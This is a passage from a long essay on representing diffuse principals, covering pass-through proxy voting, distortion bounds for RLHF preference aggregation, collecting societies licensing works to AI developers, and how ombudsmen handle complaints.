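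The largest programme for individual investors is Investor Choice, run by the American asset manager Vanguard. According to Vanguard (2026), participation rose from 82,000 investors in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026. Most of that growth came from opening the programme to more people. The number of eligible investors grew from about 4 million (Vanguard 2025) to nearly 22 million (Vanguard's *Investor Choice* page), so the participation rate rose only from about 2 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Participants held about $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion in eligible funds, or just under 4 per cent.

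Those who did choose wanted different things. Weighted by assets, 38 per cent picked a policy of voting with company boards, 28 per cent the funds' own policy, 22 per cent a policy focused on wealth, and 12 per cent one focused on environmental and social issues. People who had chosen an investment for its values tended to vote for those values too. In 2025, the environmental and social policy drew 80 per cent of selections in a fund that already screened for such issues, but no more than 16 per cent in any other fund.

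Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that 85 per cent of investors in a survey for Vanguard said it was important for managers to consider their preferences. Far fewer select a voting policy when offered the choice. The fund's ordinary policy applies to everyone who doesn't select one, so the manager still controls most of the votes.

More than 900 American funds offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. In December 2026 the SEC confirmed that advisers need not vote all their clients' shares. With disclosure and the client's informed consent, they can abstain, vote only on certain matters, pass the choice to investors, or use mirror voting, which copies the proportions in which a company's other shareholders voted. A fiduciary can therefore narrow its mandate instead of trying to combine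 its clients' views. The disagreement remains, because the company will still either appoint a director or not, and the shareholders who do vote will decide which.

Splitting a decision among the principals works when each can have a different outcome. Each writer in the association could accept or refuse a licence for their own books, so nobody would need to find a collective preference, but each would then bargain with the company alone. Users of a chatbot could each choose some of its settings, but they can't each have their own rule on how it treats people who aren't users.

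### The same loss in AI training

Developers of AI models already combine many people's preferences, usually without calling it voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the answer they prefer from each pair. The developer fits one reward model to all these comparisons and trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model treats the comparisons as if they came from a single person with somewhat inconsistent tastes.

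Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much users can lose from this. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could have given its users to the average utility it actually gives them. A distortion of 1 means that the model always gives users the highest possible average utility, while a distortion of 3 means that it could give them as little as a third of that.

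The model assumes that each person's utility for an answer is between 0 and 1, and that people choose with some randomness. The chance that someone picks answer x over answer y is 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is their utility and β measures how closely choices follow utilities. With β = 5, someone whose utility for x is 0.2 higher than for y will pick x 73 per cent of the time, and someone whose utility for x is 1 higher will pick it more than 99 per cent of the time.

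Suppose 69 per cent of users slightly prefer answer A, valuing it at 0.2 and B at 0, while 31 per cent strongly prefer B, valuing it at 1 and A at 0. With β = 5, A wins about 50.7 per cent of the comparisons, so a developer who goes by the comparisons will choose it. But A's average utility is 0.138, less than half of B's 0.31. The randomness in users' choices helps here, because people with weak preferences sometimes pick the answer they like less, which reveals a little about how strongly they feel. If everyone always picked their favourite, A could win with barely half the users and almost no benefit to any of them, and the distortion would have no upper limit.

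Gölz and colleagues prove bounds both for when the developer can choose any answer and for when training must keep the model close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require. The bounds are for very large numbers of comparisons, and "about" means that we omit terms that become negligible as β grows.

| Method | Free choice of answer | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
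| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most a constant times β² | At least exponential in β, and unlimited for some ways of choosing the pairs |

The exact minimum in the first row is (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), or about 2.5 when β = 5. No way of combining the comparisons can go below this minimum, because they do not contain enough information. Collecting several comparisons from each user does not remove the limit for RLHF or Nash learning. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

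When the model can choose any answer, RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that picks the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons. RLHF does much worse when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour, probably because the sizes of the estimated rewards then matter as well as their order.

Nash learning is a method for finding a mix of answers that no rival mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. For the writers' cycle, that mix is R, P and C a third of the time each. Choosing this way may be reasonable for a chatbot that answers similar questions millions of times, but it would be an odd way for trustees to make a single decision, since the law expects them to weigh the relevant considerations rather than choose at random.

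These are worst cases, and a typical group of users may lose much less. The analysis also puts everyone's utility on the same scale from 0 to 1, so it assumes an answer to the problem of comparing different people's utilities, which Harsanyi's theorem left open. Because distortion is based on average utility, a method can have low distortion and still serve a small group badly every time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion for separate groups, which is closer to the due regard that a fiduciary owes each beneficiary.

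## Collecting societies: pooling rights, licensing AI companies and dividing the money

The 300 writers in the earlier example could not agree on one answer to an AI company. A collecting society, which licenses its members' works together and shares out the fees, seldom needs that kind of agreement. Its members don't have to agree on what the money is for, though they must agree on a price and a rule for dividing the money.

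### From the member's right to the member's payment

Members start by assigning their rights to the society or authorising it to license them. A songwriter who authorised a society in 1995 to license radio stations may not have authorised it to license AI training, in which case the society has to ask again. The European Union's *Directive 2014/26/EU* (2014) lists the society's other tasks as granting licences, auditing users, monitoring use, enforcing rights, and collecting and distributing the revenue.

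A tariff sets the price of a licence. A shop might pay by floor area, a broadcaster a percentage of its revenue, and an employer a fee for each member of staff. One society often controls nearly all the songs or texts that a customer needs, so customers worry about overcharging. *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a seminar presentation, notes that societies' strong bargaining position has led to claims of abuse. One of its examples is a case that two television companies brought against Stim, the Swedish music society. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2008 that Stim could charge a share of a broadcaster's revenue if the fee broadly reflected how much music the broadcaster used and no more precise method was available at a reasonable cost.

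After collecting the fees, the society deducts its costs and distributes the rest. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Directive, owners should normally get their money within nine months of the end of the financial year in which the society collected it. Payments across borders take longer. If a Swedish society collects a fee for a French songwriter in January 2025, it has until the end of September 2026 to pay the French society, which then has six more months to pay the songwriter. Missing information about who owns a song can extend both deadlines.

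A French songwriter whom a Swedish collecting society represents through a French society has no vote in the Swedish one. The Swedish society's members could therefore vote to pay for a cultural fund with money owed to her and other foreign owners. To prevent this, the European Union bars a society from discriminating against owners it represents through another society, and from deducting anything except management fees from their money without the other society's express consent.

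Article 4 of the Directive comes closest to fiduciary law. It requires a society to act in the best interests of the owners it represents and forbids it from imposing obligations on them that are not objectively necessary. The society must keep their money separate from its own, and its managers must declare their conflicts of interest every year. Members meet at least once a year to vote on the rules for distribution, deductions and unclaimed money. They can leave on no more than six months' notice. Members and other interested parties can report a breach to a national authority. The European Union suggests that the authority's sanctions may include ordering the dismissal of negligent directors.

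These are stronger rights than most pension members have. But the Directive lets countries permit voting limits based on how much money each member receives from the society, so the members who gain most from the current formula may have the most say over changing it.

### How the formula decides who gains

Copyright Agency's *Annual licence fees from businesses* (2026) shows how the Australian society for text and images divided the fees from one licence, which lets companies and associations copy published material for their staff. The society distributed the money in April 2026.

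| Step | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Licence fees to March 2026 | 8.90 |
| Administration, 14.9 per cent | −1.33 |
| Cultural fund, 1.5 per cent | −0.13 |
| **Left to distribute** | **7.44** |
| Newspaper and magazine publishers, 52 per cent | 3.87 |
| Books, journals, magazines and websites, 40 per cent | 2.98 |
| Writers' annual distribution, 7 per cent | 0.52 |
| Artists' annual distribution, 1 per cent | 0.07 |

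The last four amounts come from applying the society's percentages to the A$7.44 million. The society also distributed some smaller sums, including A$670,000 that it had set aside for expenses in earlier years and not spent. That money went to the 2026 recipients, who were not necessarily the people whose earlier payments had been reduced to set it aside.

Copyright Agency raised the newspapers' share from 49 to 52 per cent because the licence now also covers staff who use news articles in prompts for generative AI tools. The extra three percentage points are worth about A$223,000, but whether the other members lost money depends on how much the AI extension earned. If it earned about A$440,000 after deductions, the other pools received what they would have received without it. If it earned less, book publishers and writers subsidised the newspapers, and if it earned more, the newspapers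 subsidised them. The information sheet does not give the extension's earnings, so members cannot tell from it whether either group subsidised the other.

The society then divides the newspaper pool mainly by how often its customers used each title in digital press clippings. This may not match how often people paste each newspaper's articles into a chatbot.

The rule for the books pool has a larger effect on individual owners. Titles that market research identified, or that customers reported to the society's sales staff, count five times as much as other titles. About 21,300 more titles receive the base rate only because they are in the society's database with a subject classification. The table compares this rule with three alternatives, assuming that 1,000 titles qualify for the higher rate and leaving out the websites that the society adds from media monitoring.

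| Rule | Each of the 1,000 identified titles | Each of the 21,300 others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A$133 | A$133 |
| Five times the base rate (the actual rule) | A$566 | A$113 |
| Twenty times the base rate | A$1,441 | A$72 |
| Identified titles only | A$2,976 | nothing |

The publisher of a standard reference book that every law firm copies would prefer the last rule. A publisher with hundreds of little-read journals would prefer the first, and journals make up more than three-quarters of the titles on the base rate. Paying only for known use rewards the works that customers value. But surveys miss a lot of copying, and spreading some of the money more widely compensates the owners of works they missed. Better tracking would narrow the disagreement, but members would have to pay for it through a higher administration charge.

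### VG Wort and the publishers' share

A formula can also send money to people who have no right to it. VG Wort, the German society for authors and publishers of text, collects payments that German law requires for uses such as private copying. For decades, VG Wort gave publishers a fixed share, as much as half for some kinds of work. Martin Vogel, an author of academic works, sued to recover what it had deducted from his payments.

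On 21 April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour on the main point. It treated the society as holding the money on trust for the people whose rights had earned it. The law gave these payment rights to authors and gave book publishers no equivalent right. A publisher could claim a share only if an author had transferred the right to the publisher and the publisher had then brought it to the society. This had usually not happened, because many authors had already assigned their rights to VG Wort and had none left to transfer. The publishers' work did make the books possible, as they argued, but it did not give them a legal claim to this money.

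VG Wort had to ask publishers to return several years of payments. It also let authors give up their back payments to their publishers, and some small publishers needed that money to survive.

Legislators then restored much of the old arrangement. In December 2016, the German parliament let authors agree, after publication or when registering a work, to give the publisher a share. The EU's 2019 copyright directive went further and allowed member states to give publishers a claim whenever an author had transferred or licensed rights to them. Germany used this option in 2021, but guaranteed authors at least two-thirds of the money.

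One author with a lawyer therefore enforced the society's duty for everyone, which a single member of a large group can rarely do. He succeeded because the court could look up who owned the payment rights. The ruling had less effect on the dispute over what publishers deserve, because that depended on the law, which publishers could lobby to change. The two-thirds rule now settles in advance part of the conflict between VG Wort's duties to authors and its duties to publishers.

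### Money that nobody claims

Every society collects some money for works whose owners it cannot find. Under the EU Directive, a society must keep this money separate, try to identify the owners and publish a list of the works. After three years it can treat the money as undistributable, and its members decide how to use it, within any limits set by national law.

A dispute in the United States shows why this decision matters. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created a single licence for songs on streaming services, which the Mechanical Licensing Collective administers. In February 2021 the services paid the collective about $424 million in past royalties that they had not matched to owners. The Act lets the collective eventually distribute unclaimed royalties to known owners in proportion to their market share.

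Suppose $10 million remains unclaimed and a large publisher has 25 per cent of the market. The publisher gets $2.5 million, even though it keeps good records and probably owns very few of the unmatched songs. The money comes disproportionately from independent songwriters with poor paperwork. Large publishers therefore gain from each song the collective fails to match, and publishers hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on its board.

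A rival organisation that applied to run the licence in 2019 raised this conflict of interest. The US Copyright Office still chose the publishers' candidate, which had much wider support in the industry. In 2021 the Office recommended that the collective prioritise matching royalties to their owners and be prepared to hold money for longer than the legal minimum. The Act also requires publishers to pass at least half of the unclaimed royalties they receive on to songwriters, but the money goes to their own songwriters, not the ones whose royalties went unclaimed. A safer rule would require the collective to spend unclaimed money on finding owners, or on something that doesn't benefit any board member.

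### AI companies as customers

The new AI money in the Australian distribution came from employers whose staff use chatbots, not from the companies that train the models, which have been harder to sign up. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* cites a 2025 Council of the EU questionnaire that found societies in the EU still rarely licensed works for AI training. Meanwhile, developers and rights owners signed more than 79 direct agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to a British Film Institute study.

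In September 2025, Stim announced what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. The first customer was Songfox, a start-up that helps people make songs. The licence relies on software meant to trace each AI-generated song back to the works that influenced it. If this works, it could replace the surveys and clippings that societies use now, but measuring one song's influence on a model is much harder than counting radio plays. A deal with a start-up is also weak evidence of whether the largest developers would pay.

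The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency has announced a training licence for text that covers only owners who opt in. The British Equity Collecting Society (BECS), which represents performers in film and television, began by trying to prevent unpaid use. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved the right. Creative Industries News' *BECS notifies AI companies that it has exercised an opt-out* reports that members voted overwhelmingly to reserve the right at their annual meeting in November 2025. Training on their recorded performances now needs prior permission. The vote was much easier than the writers' choice among three options because members can still decide later whether to license the right, and on what terms.

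A reservation has value only if companies respect it or want a licence enough to negotiate. APRA AMCOS, the Australian music society, described its dealings with OpenAI as "Four years, not one phone call and no intention to pay". It told a parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia during that time. According to The Music, the society's chief executive, Dean Ormston, blames the companies' unwillingness to pay and points to the society's century of licensing new technologies.

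Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, wants Australia's copyright laws to change before it considers training models there. Williams's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive calling copyright a "gating problem" and reports Ormston's reply that the society would negotiate a price if OpenAI explained what it needed. Both accounts come from parties to a negotiation, but they agree that OpenAI was not seeking a licence on the existing terms.

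Collecting societies gained their bargaining power over customers who could not go elsewhere. A Sydney radio station, for example, needs an Australian licence because it has to broadcast in Australia. An AI company can train its model in another country and then sell access to Australians, so a refusal by the Australian society may have little effect on it. The company can also buy licences directly from a few large publishers or record labels and do without everyone else's work.

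A society can still sue. GEMA, the German music society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, in a case few songwriters could have afforded alone. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, the Munich court found that a model's memorisation of training data could infringe copyright.

Societies can also ask for too much. Still (2026), in *Licensing works for AI*, asks whether Nordic societies comply with the 2014 Directive when they extend licences to uses that copyright exceptions already permit. She considers it clear that a company needs permission to include protected works in an AI system's output, and that nobody needs permission for a use that an exception plainly covers. Much AI training falls between these cases because the scope of the data-mining exceptions is uncertain. Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI* takes the broad view that developing or commercialising any AI model requires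 a licence.

Suppose a society charges a university for data mining that the research exception already allows. The society's members gain, and the university pays for something it could have done for free. A duty of loyalty to the members won't prevent this and may encourage it. The university has to rely on rules about how societies treat customers, such as the Directive's requirement to negotiate in good faith.

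### Opt-in, extended and statutory licences

An extended collective licence covers rights owners who never joined the society as well as its members. A statutory licence replaces the owner's permission with a right to payment.

| | Opt-in licence | Extended licence | Statutory licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Owners who join the scheme | Members, and similar owners who have not opted out | Every work that the statute covers |
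| Consent | Each owner agrees | Members authorise the society, and others can leave | The legislature decides for everyone |
| Can the owner refuse? | Yes | Yes, by opting out | No |
| Can the AI company refuse to buy? | Yes | Yes | It must pay if it uses the works |
| Bargaining power | Weak if the company can do without the members' works | Stronger, because one deal covers much more | Depends mainly on whoever sets the rate |

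The main weakness of opt-in schemes is incomplete coverage. Kluwer Copyright Blog points out that small and independent creators are the most exposed to competition from AI and the least likely to have the time or knowledge to join. Without them the catalogue has gaps, so a developer that buys the licence still risks being sued by someone who hasn't joined.

Extended licences fill most of those gaps, and Denmark has begun to use them for AI. Foged (2026) reports in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* that the Danish Ministry of Culture approved one on 8 December 2025, covering both data mining and the use of works in AI tools. A national licence applies only in its own country and cannot override the EU's data-mining exception, so it can operate only where an owner has validly reserved the right to mine, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog. A novelist would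 have to reserve that right to prevent free use, and also opt out of the collective licence if she wanted to prevent all use. Developers with direct licences might also have to pay twice for the same works.

Another weakness of opting out is that a finished AI model may still contain what it learned from a song after the songwriter withdraws it from a training licence, and removing this is very difficult without training the model again. A radio station can stop playing a song that is withdrawn from its licence. Spain's draft decree of November 2024, the first attempt in the EU to create an extended licence specifically for generative AI, would have given developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out, but it did not explain how that would work for models already on sale. The government withdrew the decree two months later, after strong opposition from authors'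 organisations.

A statutory licence avoids the opt-out problem by giving rights holders no choice. International copyright law limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal use of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. Kluwer Copyright Blog argues that a statutory licence narrow enough to pass this test would give developers too little legal certainty, while one broad enough to be useful would probably fail it. Exceptions for private copying also affect an enormous number of works and pass the test, so the scale of AI training may not rule out a statutory licence. The loss of any right to refuse is the harder problem, because compensation does not help a writer who objects to the use itself.

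Australia is now choosing among these models. In October 2025 the Attorney-General's Department ruled out a data-mining exception and said it would examine a paid collective licence. Williams reports that documents a senator made public in September 2026 described two options. One would let a company train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made deals with enough rights companies. The other resembles an extended licence, since deals with societies and similar organisations would also cover non-members in the same industry. Under both, creators who wanted to opt out would have to protect their work digitally.

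News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights owners' groups object that this reverses the default, letting a company use a work unless its owner acts. They also expect it to lower the price of voluntary licences. Their objection is strongest for individual artists, who may not know how to block a web crawler. But requiring every owner's permission would exclude many of the same artists, because no AI company will negotiate with each of them. A parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the government make it easier for creators to get paid. Bansal (2026) notes that the committee did not say how, and that the government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

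### Making developers pay, and paying creators

The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026 is meant to strengthen voluntary licensing. It calls on the European Commission to support collective agreements in each sector and to make AI companies fully transparent about their training data. If a company failed to comply, the law would presume that it had infringed copyright unless it proved otherwise. The resolution also calls for the EU's intellectual property office to manage copyright owners' opt-outs. It is not binding, but the presumption would help collecting societies because AI companies currently hold the evidence the societies need. A society can send an inspector to a bar to hear what music is playing, but it cannot see what a company used to train a model.

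Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes dropping individual permission for training on publicly available material. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of that revenue into one fund, wherever they trained the models. This would remove the advantage of training abroad that weakens APRA AMCOS's position. In return, owners could no longer reserve publicly available works against training, though they could still put them behind a paywall and license them separately. Research would be exempt, and so would releasing a model under an open-source licence, until somebody sold access to it.

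Most of the money would go to creators and other rights owners through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Open Future, a European think tank, consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs but takes sole responsibility for the proposal. The proposal does not set the size of the shares, an issue VG Wort's members fought over for years.

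Even a large total can also produce very small payments when it is divided among many works. If a fund collected €500 million, spent 15 per cent on administration and divided the rest equally among 50 million works, each work would earn €8.50. If authors were guaranteed half, the author of one work would receive €4.25. The *Bartz* settlement could pay far more per work because it covered a fixed list of fewer than 500,000 books.

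Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members represent both individual creators and large businesses, argues that the Australian proposals would leave creators with a tiny fraction of their work's value. A small payment doesn't prove this, because a single work may be worth very little to the model even when the whole collection is worth a great deal. Removing one novel from a training set of millions of works would hardly affect the model. The stronger complaint is that creators could lose the right to refuse and receive only a few euros in return.

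A collecting society could negotiate a high fee from an AI company and still do little for the authors it bargained for, because a publisher may own an author's rights outright or have a contract that lets it keep most of the income. The amount authors received, reported separately from the amount publishers received, would therefore be a better measure of the society's performance than the total it distributed.

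### Why money is easier to share than behaviour

Collecting societies manage disagreement partly because copyright law has already decided who owns what. Members argue about weights and deductions, but they start with a list of works and owners, and usually some evidence of use. Nobody has a registered share in how a chatbot answers questions about abortion, or in when it should refuse a request, so a body that represented users on such questions would first have to decide whose views counted and how much.

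Money can also be divided. If half of a society's members favour newspapers and half favour books, the society can pay something to both. An AI system that must either report a suspected crime or keep it confidential has to choose one in each case. Individual opt-outs also work less well for AI systems. A writer who withdraws her books from a licence has little effect on other writers, but a user who turns off a safeguard against harassment affects the person being harassed.

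Mistakes about money are easier to repair than mistakes in advice. Copyright Agency could return unspent expenses in a later year, and VG Wort could ask publishers for repayment, though this was painful. If an AI system gives a million people advice that most of them would have rejected on reflection, changing a formula later cannot undo that advice.

Societies sometimes make collective choices about AI companies' conduct. The British performers decided to withhold permission for training, and a licence could forbid a company to imitate a living singer's voice. Members can agree on such terms most easily when the terms protect something each member already has a right to control. A society's record of distributing royalties is weak evidence that it could decide for its members how an AI system should treat everyone else.

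## Ombudsmen: complaint, investigation and recommendation

Ombudsmen deal with complaints from people who object to how an institution treated them. Collecting societies can divide money, but they can do little about such complaints. One person's complaint is enough to start an investigation, so an ombudsman doesn't need to work out what a whole group wants.

### From prosecution to published criticism

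Charles XII of Sweden created the post of Supreme Ombudsman, the first ombudsman, in 1713, when he had been away at war for more than a decade. The ombudsman was to prosecute on the king's behalf and make sure people obeyed his laws. The constitution of 1809 gave parliament its own ombudsman to supervise judges and officials and prosecute those who acted unlawfully.

Axberger (2009), then one of Sweden's parliamentary ombudsmen, describes in *The Original Recipe* how the job later changed. Most of his nineteenth-century predecessors were keen prosecutors. Later ombudsmen began to criticise officials publicly instead, provided the officials admitted that they had acted unlawfully. Prosecution became rare, and legislation in the 1970s greatly narrowed officials' criminal liability. Axberger finds that authorities respect the ombudsmen's decisions "almost surprisingly well" with or without prosecution.

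The ombudsmen kept strong investigative powers. The constitutional text in the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Instrument of Government* gives them access to the records of courts and authorities and obliges officials to supply any information they request. Most modern ombudsmen similarly combine wide access to information with weak sanctions.

### How a complaint becomes a recommendation

The European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's own institutions, follows a fairly typical process, which starts by checking whether a complaint is admissible. The complaint must concern maladministration, such as long delays, unjustified secrecy or an institution ignoring its own rules, and the complainant must already have tried to resolve the matter with the institution. According to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, the office dealt with 3,490 new complaints that year and opened inquiries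 into 480 of them, or 13.8 per cent. In most of the other cases, it advised the complainant or transferred the complaint to another complaints body.

Investigators then question the institution and can inspect its files. Many institutions fix the problem at this stage. For example, a subcontractor on an EU programme in Latin America finished work in October 2024 and was still unpaid when he complained in May 2025. After the ombudsman opened an inquiry, the Commission apologised and paid the main contractor with interest, and the contractor paid him.

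If the institution doesn't settle, the ombudsman can propose a solution, make a formal finding of maladministration and recommend a remedy. The institution replies, and the ombudsman checks what it has done. In 2024 the office found that the Commission was taking too long to decide whether companies could keep using certain dangerous chemicals, and recommended that it review its procedures. The Commission did not address this in its reply, and it rejected a second recommendation, to dismiss incomplete applications promptly. The ombudsman closed the case in 2025 by repeating that the Commission needed to do more.

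Of the 405 inquiries that the office closed in 2025, 63 per cent ended in a settlement or at least a partial solution. It found maladministration in 4.2 per cent and none in 18.3 per cent. Many institutions fixed the problem before the ombudsman reached a finding, so the 4.2 per cent figure does not mean that institutions were nearly always right.

### Inquiries without a complainant

Many ombudsmen can also open an own-initiative inquiry without a complaint, which is useful when the people affected are unlikely to complain. The Welsh public services ombudsman gained this power in 2019 and first used it to examine how councils reviewed their decisions about homeless people. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which covers UK government departments and the NHS in England, must wait for a complaint.

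An own-initiative inquiry can also test whether one failure is part of a pattern. In 2025 the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had recorded no action for three years in a case about airport noise in Spain. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints* (2026) announces a wider inquiry into how the Commission handles allegations, like this one, that a member state has broken EU law. Even the prospect of an inquiry can put pressure on an institution. The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, warns in The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* that she will consider an inquiry if the Commission does not improve public access to its documents.

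These inquiries are rare, however. At most 12 of the 492 that her office opened in 2025 began without a complaint.

### Why an ombudsman is not the complainant's agent

The title "ombudsman" is misleading because the Swedish word "ombud" means a representative, such as a lawyer acting for a client. Axberger considers whether a Swedish ombudsman represents parliament, the public, the complainant or human rights, and concludes that the real principal is the constitution. He thinks ombudsmen have a duty to defend officials against unfounded complaints, and calls them "guardians of the public interest, not advocates of any specific group or individual".

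A trustee must take the beneficiaries' side against outsiders. An ombudsman gives up that loyalty in return for credibility with both sides. An institution is probably more willing to open its files to someone who may clear it, and its critics have more reason to believe an ombudsman who does clear it. An ombudsman also does not have to serve principals who want opposite things, because none of them is a client.

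Because the ombudsman is independent, complainants have nobody to argue their case and cannot tell the ombudsman which points to press or when to settle. A user complaining about an AI company would face its lawyers and engineers alone unless someone else provided an advocate.

Ombudsmen also tend to focus more on how an institution made a decision than on whether the decision was right. Axberger argues that an authority that followed the correct procedure and stayed within its powers should get the benefit of the doubt on the merits. Such an ombudsman could readily establish that an AI company had ignored its own appeals process, but would have much less to say about whether a chatbot should discuss suicide with teenagers.

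Because of these limits, an ombudsman is better suited to checking a representative than to replacing one. The Pensions Ombudsman already checks pension trustees, as in the *Edge* case. A body representing AI users could owe them loyalty, while a separate ombudsman handled complaints about that body.

### Recommendations and binding decisions

| Office | Whom people complain about | Who must follow its decision |
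|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | EU institutions | Nobody |
| Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | UK government departments and the NHS in England | Nobody |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the UK | The firm, if the complainant accepts the decision |
| Pensions Ombudsman | UK pension schemes and those who run them | Both sides, subject to an appeal on a point of law |

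The PHSO considers more than 43,000 complaints a year, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman unveils new five-year strategy*. Its best-known recent investigation concerned women born in the 1950s whose state pension age had risen. In March 2024 the PHSO found that the government had been too slow to tell them about the change and recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each. It doubted that the government would comply and asked Parliament to step in. In December 2024 the government apologised for the delay but refused to pay, citing a cost of up to £10.5 billion.

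A public body may also dispute the ombudsman's authority to judge it. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Karl Banister, Deputy PHSO Ombudsman on the Special Reports* (2026), a summary of parliamentary correspondence, describes two cases about the Charity Commission's handling of safeguarding complaints. The PHSO took both to Parliament because the Commission had not put right the injustice the PHSO had found. In March 2026 a court confirmed that the PHSO could assess whether the Commission's own reviews had dealt with the failings.

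Financial firms are less able to refuse. Parliament created the Financial Ombudsman Service as a free alternative to the courts, and a complainant who dislikes its decision can still sue. The service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) records 214,872 new cases and a cost of £1,174 per resolved case. The service upheld 30 per cent of complaints, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

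The Pensions Ombudsman describes its determinations as "final, binding and enforceable in court", but few complaints reach that stage. Pensions Age's *TPO has ‘most productive’ year on record* reports that the office resolved 10,793 complaints in the year to March 2026, closing about three-quarters at the assessment stage and only 377 by determination. It upheld 45 per cent of those 377 at least in part. An ombudsman with binding power must hear anyone who could lose by the decision, as *Edge* showed.

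Firms that must obey an ombudsman also have a strong interest in the standard it applies. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides what is "fair and reasonable", which can demand more of a firm than the regulator's rules do. A bill introduced in May 2026 would require the service to find that a firm acted fairly whenever it had met the relevant rules as the regulator intended them. If a rule were ambiguous, the service would have to ask the regulator to interpret it. The change should make decisions more predictable. But the "fair and reasonable" standard, much like a fiduciary's deliberately vague duties, can cover conduct that the rules miss. Copying the narrower test for AI would be risky, because the rules for AI are newer and probably have more gaps.

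### What the success rates leave out

An ombudsman's upheld rate depends on which complaints are counted. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (2025) decided 3,008 complaints about adult care in England in 2024–25. It investigated 907 and upheld 776, which is 86 per cent of those it investigated but 26 per cent of those it decided. A campaign group made the same point in criticising the PHSO, describing its record as "60% of 2%", or little more than 1 per cent of complaints, in a letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026).

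The share of complaints upheld also depends on the mix of cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 26 per cent of complaints in April to June 2026, or 30 per cent excluding complaints about commission on car loans.

Compliance rates look more impressive. Councils and care providers complied with 99 per cent of the recommendations on adult care. In cases closed in 2024, EU institutions accepted 72 per cent of the European Ombudsman's proposed solutions, suggestions and formal recommendations combined. They accepted 89 per cent of the solutions and 78 per cent of the suggestions, so the rate for formal recommendations must have been below 72 per cent. A lower rate is to be expected, because the institution has usually already declined to settle by the time it receives a formal recommendation.

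A compliance rate covers only the ombudsman's recommendations, so it leaves out everyone whose complaint the office turned away. It also gives a £100 payment the same weight as a reform affecting millions, so the refusal to compensate the women in the pension case would barely change it. An ombudsman could raise its rate by asking for less. An institution can also comply in every case without changing how it treats people who don't complain.

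The rate can also understate an ombudsman's influence because, as the European Ombudsman warns, it records replies at one moment and may miss later effects. For example, her office investigated the Commission's contacts with tobacco lobbyists in 2016 but could praise its new safeguards only in 2025. A better test would be to audit a random sample of an institution's decisions every few years and see whether it makes fewer mistakes.

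### Who complains and who does not

Complaints are a biased sample of what happens to diffuse principals. To complain, a person must notice the harm, work out who caused it, know that the ombudsman exists and have the energy to persist. Only 54 per cent of the public had heard of the Financial Ombudsman Service in 2025–26, after 25 years of operation. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists "possible barriers to access for some communities" among the ombudsman's remaining challenges.

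The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how far complaints can understate a problem. In 2017 the National Ombudsman rightly criticised the tax authority for stopping the benefits of 232 families during a fraud investigation. It later emerged that the authority had used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose whom to check, and the government recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

The number of complaints also depends on who gains from making them. Claims firms and other professional representatives brought half of the Financial Ombudsman Service's cases in 2024–25. After the Service began charging them in April 2025, their share fell to 18 per cent. Complaints about irresponsible lending fell from 71,682 to 24,975 in a year, and better lending is very unlikely to explain a drop that large. Many of the cases no longer brought were probably weak, since the Service upheld about 27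 per cent of represented complaints in 2024–25, against 37 per cent of those that consumers brought themselves. But some people with good cases may have needed a representative to bring them.

AI tools are also changing who complains. The European Ombudsman attributes part of a 54 per cent rise in complaints in 2025 to people learning about the office from AI. The tools often gave bad advice, and inadmissible complaints rose by 86 per cent. New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman says in *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) that AI can help people express their concerns but can also make complaints unfocused and add inaccurate information.

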